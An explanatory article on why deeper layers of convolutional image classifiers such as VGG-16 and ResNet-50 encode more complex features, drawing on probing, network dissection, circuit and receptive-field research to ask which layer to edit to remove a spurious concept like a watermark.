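# Why deeper layers of a convolutional network encode more complex features, and which layer to change to remove a concept

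## What is a layer, what is a concept, and what does removal mean?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image through a sequence of simple operations called layers. It is most often used for classification, where it takes a photograph and gives a score to each class in the training data, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Papers and textbooks commonly describe the layers as a hierarchy, in which early layers, near the input, detect edges and colours, and late layers, near the output, detect parts of objects and whole objects. A deeper layer is one closer to the output.

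A trained network sometimes relies on a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark that happens to appear on many photographs of one class. Several methods can suppress such a feature inside the trained network, and each must be applied at some layer. If early layers encode simple features and late layers encode complex ones, an engineer should be able to choose the layer by judging how complex the unwanted feature is. Whether this works depends on what "layer", "concept", "complex" and "removal" mean, and only "layer" has a settled meaning.

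### Layers

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across these channels. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one entry in a new grid (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives a large sum wherever the image brightens from left to right, so its output is a map of one kind of edge. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own channel. A filter in the next layer spans all of those channels at once, so it can combine an edge map with a colour map.

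A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the convolution and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation. Pooling then shrinks the grids by summarising small windows, most often by keeping the largest value in each. The stride is how far a filter or window moves between positions, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the output. Each unit depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. The network ends with a linear classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, called the penultimate layer.

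Most of the experiments on this subject use one of two networks, VGG-16 or ResNet-50. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every output of the previous layer. The last of the three is the classifier. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which groups 48 of its 50 layers into 16 blocks of three convolutions. After the last block, it averages each channel over the whole image and passes the averages to a single linear classifier.

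What sets ResNet-50 apart is the residual connection. Each block computes a function F of its input x and adds the input back:

output = x + F(x)

He and colleagues wanted to cure an odd failure. An ordinary 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, even on its own training images, although the longer network could in principle have copied the shorter one and left its extra layers idle. With residual connections, idling is easy: F only has to output zero. The 34-layer network's error on ImageNet, the standard collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. The connection also matters for the question of where features sit, because something that an early block computes can travel by addition to a much later layer without any block computing it again. (Where the number of channels changes, the path may apply a linear projection.)

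### An unwanted concept: the "carton" watermark

Some ImageNet photographs labelled "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), the watermark is generally in the middle of the picture, and a domain name or timestamp often appears in the bottom right corner. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) computed a heat map for each image, showing which pixels supported VGG-16's decision, and then grouped similar heat maps. In some groups of "carton" images, the supporting pixels were on the watermarks.

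The "Clever Hans" of their title was a horse in Berlin that became famous in the early 1900s for apparently doing arithmetic. In 1907 it turned out that Hans was getting the answers from the examiner's body language. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model performs well by exploiting features that correlate with the labels but have nothing to do with the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that authors seldom define the term formally and treats it as equivalent to "shortcut", which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) defines as a feature that predicts the label in training but not under deployment conditions. The unwanted concept itself, here the watermark, is called an artefact.

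A network does not necessarily use an artefact in its data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied a photograph collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). One classifier, a shallow model built on Fisher vectors, depended on the tag so heavily that pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a deep network fine-tuned on the same pictures. However, that network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue.

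Chinese watermarks affect more than the "carton" class. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random strings of characters onto 998 ordinary images and compared the outputs of 20 ImageNet networks with and without the stamp. The scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also responded. They cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, in which Li and colleagues (2022) found that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images reduced performance by an average of 10.6%. Reliance on irrelevant features can have more serious consequences in medicine. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) recounts a study of chest X-rays in which some networks classified COVID-19 just as well after the researchers had covered the lungs.

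Whether something counts as an artefact depends on the task. When Bykov and colleagues used Latin letters instead of Chinese characters, the most responsive classes were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", for which writing is legitimate evidence.

### Concepts as directions

We have to find the watermark in a network before we can remove it. For each image, a layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions, so a collection of images becomes a cloud of points. This space has about 3.2 million dimensions for the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 (64 channels of 224×224) and 2,048 for the penultimate layer of ResNet-50.

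A linear probe is the simplest way to test what such a cloud contains. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They freeze the network and train a separate linear classifier to predict some property of the image from one layer's activations. The probe measures the layer without changing the network. When they probed ResNet-50 for the ImageNet classes, the error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

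That fall reflects a change in the form of the information about the image, not an increase in its amount. When one layer's activations alone determine the next layer's, the later layer can hold no more information about the image than the earlier one. Alain and Bengio illustrate the change in form with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph. A successful probe therefore shows that a property is easy to read from a layer, while a failed probe may only mean that the property is there in a form that no linear classifier can use.

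A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction obtained from the probe. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define a concept by examples, such as photographs of striped things for the concept of stripes, plus a set of random photographs for contrast. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations at one chosen layer. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line on a flat surface, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to it (its normal), pointing to the side with the concept. Sometimes a few dozen examples are enough, and in one test the researchers used 30 pictures per concept from an image search.

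The CAV gives a way to test whether a class score depends on the concept. Write a for the activations of an image at the chosen layer, h(a) for the score that the rest of the network computes from them for some class, and v for the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity score is

S = ∇h(a) · v

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the class score changes as each activation changes. The product is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move a tiny step towards the concept. Take a layer with only two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a small push towards the concept raises the score. Kim and colleagues compute S for every image of a class and report the fraction for which it is positive.

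Any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep only concepts whose scores stay consistent. A CAV labelled "striped" may also point towards red as much as towards stripes if most of the striped examples are red. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement. Removing one of two entangled concepts damages the other.

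### What "complex" means

A concept can be complex because it covers a large area of the image, because detecting it takes many computing steps, or because people consider it abstract. These properties often occur together, as in a street scene, but not always.

VGG's design shows that the area a layer sees and the number of steps leading to it can vary separately. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that three 3×3 layers in a row see the same 7×7 patch as one layer with a 7×7 filter, but apply three ReLUs instead of one. In their tests, adding three layers with 1×1 filters to a 13-layer network, which added steps but no area, reduced the error. Giving those added layers 3×3 filters, which also increased the area, reduced it further. So both contribute, and neither replaces the other. The blue padding around the aeroplanes is an example of large area with few steps, since it runs around the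 picture but involves almost no computation.

The term "abstract" is even looser. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV for "CEO", which they describe as a more abstract concept, and used it to rank photographs of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the "CEO" pictures included suits and ties. This is only a handful of images, but it shows how a network's representation of a concept that people would explain in terms of companies and authority can depend partly on a fabric pattern.

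The literature often uses "complex" in several senses without distinguishing them. In their review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), Hadji and Wildes write that a growing receptive field lets the network represent "more abstract characteristics of the input", which moves directly from area to abstraction. Kim and colleagues contrast simple concepts such as colours with "more abstract or complex concepts", such as people and objects, as if the two adjectives were interchangeable. The "carton" watermark can extend across much of the picture, but it consists of strokes that an edge detector would pick up, and to a person it is very concrete. A rule that assigns complex concepts to late layers is therefore unclear for the watermark unless it specifies the kind of complexity.

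### Encoding a concept and using it

A network can encode a concept, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations, without using it to choose an answer. Kim and colleagues tested this by writing captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on these photographs, and the caption named the right class always, sometimes or hardly ever, depending on the network. They could train a concept activation vector (CAV) for the caption. But the networks still recognised cabs well without the captions, so for that class they had relied mostly on the picture, even where the caption had always been correct. For cucumbers, how much they relied on the picture varied with the reliability of the captions.

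Bykov and colleagues looked for both encoding and use of Chinese watermarks. Individual units in the penultimate layers of several networks, including ResNet-18, separated stamped from clean images almost perfectly, which shows encoding. In nearly all the networks, class scores also shifted with the stamp, up to 285 of the 1,000 in one network, which shows use. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) studies a watermark that pushes predictions towards "rook". It first tests whether a direction inside the network detects the watermark, then whether the network can be stopped from relying on it.

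"Removal" can therefore mean that the network stops encoding the concept from some layer onwards, or that it still encodes the concept but stops using it. The test for the first is whether a probe fails to detect the concept in the activations after the change. The test for the second is whether adding the watermark to clean images still changes the class scores. Achieving the first also achieves the second if the information is really gone and cannot bypass the layer, because later layers then never receive it. Both conditions can fail. A linear probe may miss a concept that the following nonlinear layers can recover, and in a ResNet, if only F(x) is changed, x can still carry the watermark past the layer.

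Erasing a concept outright also does more harm to the network's performance. A network that can no longer represent writing will be worse at recognising book jackets. Anders and colleagues offer one method that erases an artefact by inserting a step after a chosen layer to suppress the artefact's direction, and another that leaves the direction in place and retrains the later layers until they ignore it.

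## What do early, middle and late layers respond to?

Researchers can find out what a layer responds to by examining its units one at a time or by testing what a classifier can predict from the whole layer's activations. The results broadly agree with the textbook account, with colours and edges dominating near the input and objects becoming more common towards the output. But the change is gradual, and the last convolutional layer still has units that respond to colour and texture.

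### Projecting activations back to pixels

The filters of the first layer are easy to inspect because they act directly on pixels and can be viewed as small colour pictures. Later filters act on the channels of the layer before, so they are hard to interpret by eye. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) got around this by running an eight-layer ImageNet network backwards. They chose one activation, set all the others in that layer to zero, and sent the result back towards the pixels. To undo the pooling, they recorded the position of the largest value in each window and put the values back in those positions. They then applied a ReLU and a flipped copy of the layer's filters, and repeated these steps for the layer below. The output is a picture of the pattern that caused the chosen activation.

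They did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel in a random sample from layers 2 to 5. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and one of its channels responded to text. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. However, one layer-5 channel responded to the grass behind the objects, which most people would call a texture.

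Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over three test photographs. Activity in a layer-5 channel fell sharply when the square covered the pattern shown by the backward projection, which suggests that the projections show what the channel actually responds to. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to writing on the car. The class score depended most on the wheel, so the network encoded the writing at a late layer without relying on it much.

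The pictures are weak evidence about whole layers. Nobody counted how many channels fit the descriptions, which depend on what the researchers saw in the pictures. Hadji and Wildes call this dependence a major limitation of visualisation in general. The recorded pooling positions also come from one photograph, so the projection will look somewhat like a piece of that photograph whatever the channel does. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), the same method gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without pooling, which has no positions to record.

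### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A "unit" in their study is a whole channel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image, marked the pixels above that level, and compared the marked region with the region of each concept:

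IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated by adding up the pixels in the intersection and in the union over all relevant images, then dividing the first total by the second. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

This threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,500, and 100 pixels are in both. The union is 2,400 pixels and the IoU is about 0.042, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 90% of the pixels it marks are not labelled "dog". According to Bau and colleagues, other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The score is also biased against very common concepts. Since a unit marks only 0.5% of pixels, even a perfect detector for a colour that fills a fifth of all pixels could not score above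 0.025.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, breaks down the units of AlexNet by layer. AlexNet is a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, and this copy was trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The types below come from short descriptions that people wrote after seeing the image patches that activated each unit most. The table includes only units whose descriptions other people accepted.

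| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

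Colour and texture units make up 55 of the 57 described units in the first layer and 35 of the 194 in the last. Most of the rise in object units happens between conv2 and conv3, in the middle of the network. Texture units are most numerous in conv4, which is not an early layer. The order of the rows reflects an informal human judgement of complexity, not a numerical score.

The automatic labels were less reliable than the human descriptions, especially in early layers. Raters accepted the automatic label for 37% of the described units in conv1 and 71% in conv5. Some errors made a unit look more sophisticated than it was. For example, the algorithm labeled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The algorithm also misses any concept that is not on its list of labels.

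A layer can carry a concept as a direction across many units even when no single unit matches it, so a low count of detectors does not show that the layer lacks the concept. Zhou and colleagues mixed the 256 channels of conv5 with a random rotation, which loses no information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When they retrained the later layers on the rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

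The training task also affects what a layer detects. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), a network trained on ImageNet had more units for object parts, with the most around conv4, while one trained on scenes had more units for whole objects. Zhou and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colourise images, because it received only greyscale images as input. Whether early layers detect colour therefore depends on the training data.

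### Do the late detectors matter?

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2020) counted the concepts that units matched in a copy of VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Two layers before the last convolutional layer, units matched 28 different objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. In the last convolutional layer, they matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of objects nearly doubled over these two layers, while the number of colours stayed the same. These counts don't show that the network uses its detectors.

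They then set the output of chosen units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

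This is good evidence that a class can depend on a few late units. It is weaker evidence about removing a concept, because the researchers chose units by their effect on a class and did not check whether the network could still represent snow without them. The label on a unit is also approximate. For one unit that matched aeroplanes, a threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is high for one unit but well short of perfect.

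### Reading concepts from a whole layer

A linear probe does not depend on single units. Kim and colleagues trained CAVs at different layers of two widely used networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and measured how accurately each CAV's classifier recognised the concept in new images. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, but rose towards the late layers for more abstract concepts, such as objects.

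A linear classifier can detect simple concepts in both early and late layers, but it detects complex concepts poorly in early layers. This complicates the rule for choosing a layer, since an engineer who wants to suppress a colour could find a direction for it in almost any layer.

Where a concept affects the class score is a separate matter. In the same networks, stripes influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while the influence of a race concept on the "ping-pong ball" score grew stronger towards the output. Comparing layers in this way requires care. As with any linear probe, Kim and colleagues treat CAV accuracy as only a lower bound on what a layer has learned. Nicolson and colleagues add that CAVs can be inconsistent across layers, so one layer may have no direction with the same effect as the concept's direction in another. The "striped" vectors at an early layer and a late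 one may therefore affect the network differently.

### From edges to circles in InceptionV1

Detectors and probes show what is present at each layer, but not how the network computes it. The most detailed work on this concerns InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. Researchers looked up which units in one layer have the strongest weights to a given unit in the next, and worked out what the combination computes. They call such a group of connected units a circuit. The circuit for small circles takes four layers:

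1. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast filters and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter responds to an edge at one angle and roughly one position, with the dark side on a particular side.
2. Units in the second layer add up Gabor filters of similar angle, including pairs with dark and light swapped. They respond to an edge whichever side is darker, and its exact position matters less.
3. The third layer has 3×3 filters, so it can combine edges at neighbouring positions. Short edges in a row form a line, and short edges at gradually changing angles form a tiny curve.
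4. In the fourth layer, some units combine tiny curves and a primitive circle detector from the third layer into a detector for small circles and eyes.

The fifth layer has units that respond to spirals, S-shapes and rough head shapes, but it also has units for simple colour patterns. *Zoom In* describes units in later layers that detect a dog's head by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car by combining wheels and windows.

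An explanation like this could sound right and still be wrong, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their account of the curve detectors by using it to build a network by hand. The artificial curve units responded to synthetic curves much as the trained units did, across a range of sizes and angles. This is stronger evidence than any picture or label, but it covers only one family of fairly simple features in one network.

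Many units resisted this kind of analysis because they respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network stores features as combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations a as a sum

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction in the layer, and each f is the amount of that direction at one position in the image. The list of directions is longer than the list of units, and training penalises the use of many at once.

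Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this to the first five layers. The known curve units left gaps at certain angles, and the autoencoder found curve features that filled several of these gaps. It also split a unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into two ordinary curve features and one double curve. The double curve shrank as Gorton increased the penalty. A second-layer unit that earlier researchers had been unable to categorise broke down into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edge detectors. All of these features are still simple, so the results add detail to the early layers and are consistent with the hierarchy. Gorton presents them as examples and did not test them systematically. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) notes that the network has yet to be understood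 on a larger scale.

More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions whether single directions are the right way to describe curves. It finds that the curve units and the autoencoder's curve features are both fragments of one structure. The activations for curves of all orientations form a closed loop within a small subspace, and a method that assigns a whole subspace to a feature captures the loop as a single feature. Removing one direction from such a subspace would weaken the response to curves at some angles and leave the response to others mostly intact.

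### How concepts in one layer feed the next

Tracing weights by hand is slow, and harder in late layers. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) automates a coarser version. The researchers take 50 images of one class and divide them into regions with similar activations, starting at the last layer and subdividing each region at the layer before. They group similar regions from different images and treat each group as a concept, without anyone supplying labels. To link an early concept to a later one, they train a CAV for the early concept and move the activations slightly in its direction. The strength of the link is the fraction of the later concept's examples that this step moves closer to the centre of their group.

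For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, oriented patterns and the colour brown in the first layer feed a concept of green and brown oriented patterns in the second. Wheels and patches of asphalt in the eighth layer feed "wheel on the road" in the ninth. In the last convolutional layer, one concept is the truck and another is the background of road, trees and people. Both strongly influence the class score.

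Kowal and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of three networks, including a vision transformer, for ten classes. The number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. In a comparison of the last two layers for the class "tow truck", over half of ResNet-50's concepts concerned the background. An unwanted background feature could therefore persist to the last layer.

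They also used the method to trace why ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw. The network represented the wheel and handlebars as parts of a tricycle, but from the second of the four layers they examined, its representation of the collapsible hood was closer to that of a rickshaw.

Accuracy fell faster when Kowal and colleagues suppressed these concepts than when they suppressed random directions, which suggests that the networks use them. In VGG-16, the average region grows from 3.5% of the image at an early layer to 46.8% at a late one. This growth is weaker evidence for the hierarchy than it appears, because it results partly from the method, which divides the image using each layer's own activations. The researchers say they expect it by design. People named the concepts by looking at example regions, as in 2013.

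### A comparison with the brain

The ventral visual pathway is a series of visual processing areas that starts at the back of the brain. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2014) found that areas further along this pathway respond to more complex features and correspond to deeper layers of a convolutional network. Using brain scans, *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) similarly found that early layers matched only areas at the back of the brain, while late layers matched areas further forward. These results make it less likely that the hierarchy is an artefact of one way of labelling units. But two systems can have stages in the same order without using the same features, so the match does not show whether a late unit responds to a dog or to its fur.

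### Do late layers respond to shape or to texture?

The main objection to the textbook picture rests on that distinction. Network Dissection cannot settle it, because fur lies inside the region labelled "dog", so a fur detector can score well as a dog detector.

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on texture or shape. They used style transfer to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. Across many such images, networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify by texture, while people tended to classify by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when it was trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so the preference for texture was not a fixed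 property of ResNet-50.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images without seeing whole shapes. Their BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 in which each feature sees only a small square of the image, and the network ignores where each feature occurs. With squares of 33×33 pixels, about 2% of a 224×224 image, the correct class was among its five best guesses 87.6% of the time. With 17×17 pixels, it matched AlexNet. So a network with many processing steps can do well on ImageNet even when each feature sees very little of the image. Brendel and Bethge suspect that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses a similar strategy, but this result does not prove it.

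Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test with conflicting cues was unfair. The transferred texture often included colours and bits of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted large-scale shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

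| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

The researchers conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. However, the columns are not quite comparable because, by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle removed over 80% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered performance more. The comparison with people is safer because they saw the same altered images as the network. The network with basic training lost far more performance than people did, both when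 local shape was reduced and when texture was.

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Each piece of the 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel square in the original image would cross a cut. A network that relied on features of BagNet's size would therefore also do badly on the shuffled images. The two groups may often be using "texture" and "local shape" for the same thing, such as an eye or a patch of wrinkled skin. Both sets of results are evidence against the idea that a basic ResNet-50 recognises objects mainly by their overall outline.

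All three studies measure the network's final answer and do not compare layers, so they do not show whether late layers fail to encode overall shape or encode it but the network doesn't use it. Earlier work cited by Burgert and colleagues supports the second possibility. It found shape features in deeper layers that the networks did not consistently use for classification.

How much the networks relied on a cue also depended on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the colour datasets. On aerial and satellite images, weakening the texture reduced accuracy much more than it did on ordinary photographs. In these networks, the final decision can depend heavily on a feature as simple as colour or texture.

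## Why are early layers limited to simple features?

A unit in an early layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, and only a few nonlinear operations separate it from the pixels. Both limits come from the network's design, so they hold for any weights and any training data. They explain part of the progression from edges to objects because they prevent early layers from representing large or intricate features, though late layers can still represent simple ones.

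### How much of the image a unit covers

The width of a receptive field depends on the strides and on the kernel size, which is the width of the filter or pooling window. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields*, calculate it one layer at a time:

r(l) = r(l−1) + (k(l) − 1) × s(1) × s(2) × … × s(l−1)

Here r(l) is the width in pixels at layer l, k(l) is that layer's kernel size, and each s is the stride of an earlier layer. The calculation starts from r(0) = 1, a single pixel. Pooling layers count as layers. A ReLU adds nothing to the width because it works on one number at a time.

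In VGG-16, the receptive field is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels wide after the first convolution and 5 after the second. The first pooling layer has a 2×2 window and a stride of 2, so it adds one pixel and leaves neighbouring entries in the grid two pixels apart. Each 3×3 convolution in the next group therefore adds 4 pixels instead of 2. After the fourth pooling layer, each convolution adds 32. In the table, conv3_3 means the third convolution in the third group, and the last column shows the number of ReLUs between the input pixels and the layer's output.

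| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of a 224×224 image | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3 × 3 | 0.02% | 1 |
| conv2_2 | 14 × 14 | 0.4% | 4 |
| conv3_3 | 40 × 40 | 3.2% | 7 |
| conv4_3 | 92 × 92 | 17% | 10 |
| conv5_3 | 196 × 196 | 77% | 13 |

The last pooling layer widens the receptive field to 212 pixels, matching the figure in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019). The paper gives 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the image. Residual connections create several paths from the image to a unit, and the path that covers the most pixels sets the size of the field.

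A 3-pixel window can contain an edge, a dot or a change of colour, but it cannot show whether the edge belongs to a leaf or a letter. A 14-pixel window can hold a corner or part of a pen stroke. A 40-pixel window could hold an eye, a patch of fur or one character of a watermark, and a 92-pixel window could hold a dog's head in a photograph of the whole dog. Most objects fit only in the window at conv5_3. Whether an object fits depends on its size in pixels, so the 40-pixel window at conv3_3 can hold a distant car but not one that fills the photograph.

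A small window can also contain more information than its size suggests. BagNet, which classified ImageNet images from 33-pixel squares, often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. According to Brendel and Bethge, it recognised grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck. These squares are smaller than the window at conv3_3, but BagNet processes each one through far more layers than the seven convolutions that lead to conv3_3. Window size alone therefore does not explain what conv3_3 can detect.

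The formula also applies only to one unit at one position. A linear probe or CAV that uses a whole layer combines every position, so even at the first layer it could detect the blue padding around the aeroplanes by adding up many small patches of blue. It could not detect a large feature that depends on how distant parts are arranged, unless a weighted sum captures that relationship.

### Why the usable area is smaller

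Not all pixels in the receptive field matter equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence as the rate at which a unit's output changes when the pixel changes. They call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. (Le and Borji use the same term for the full region given by the formula.)

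Influence is strongest near the centre because more paths lead from there to the unit. Take three 3×3 layers, which together cover a 7×7 patch. Along one row of seven pixels, the numbers of paths to the unit are

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, the centre has 49 times as much influence as the corner. With more layers the pattern approaches a bell curve, for the same reason that the distribution of the total of many dice does. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares the process to diffusion, in which each layer spreads a pixel's value a little further over its neighbours.

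For n layers with equal weights, kernel size k and a stride of 1, the standard deviation of the bell curve is

σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

With 3×3 filters, σ is 2 pixels in a 13-pixel window after 6 layers, 4 pixels in a 49-pixel window after 24 layers, and 8 pixels in a 193-pixel window after 96 layers. Quadrupling the number of layers, n, only doubles the effective field, so the effective field grows in proportion to √n and its share of the full receptive field shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

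The proof covers equal weights and random weights but not trained networks, and extending it to ReLUs takes further assumptions. When Luo and colleagues tested untrained networks, the effective field grew as n to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. In a residual network for labelling street scenes, with a full receptive field 505 pixels wide, training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels to almost 150.

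Later measurements on trained networks contradict the square-root rule. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fitted bell curves to the influence of pixels on the last convolutional layer of several ImageNet networks. The full receptive field grew from 427 pixels in ResNet-50 to 971 in ResNet-101 and 1,451 in ResNet-152, but the width of the fitted curves (σ) barely changed, at about 64, 60 and 60 pixels. (The 427 differs from the 483 above because implementations of ResNet-50 vary.)

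In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a different measure and found slight growth. They enlarged 50 ImageNet photographs to 1024×1024 pixels and looked for the smallest central area that contained half of the total influence. It covered 3.2% of the image for ResNet-101 and 3.9% for ResNet-152, or squares about 183 and 202 pixels wide. The width grew by 10%, compared with the 23% predicted by the square-root rule. In both studies, extra layers widened the effective field much less than the formula for the full field suggests.

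Residual connections are probably part of the reason. A network with D residual blocks has 2^D paths from input to output, since each path can go through a block's convolutions or skip them. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and therefore 65,536 paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) point out in *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* that most paths go through the convolutions in only about half of the blocks. Short paths carry influence only from pixels near the centre. But this argument alone still implies growth with √n, so it does not explain why the growth nearly stops. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that deep ResNets behave like collections of shallow networks, which would explain it better.

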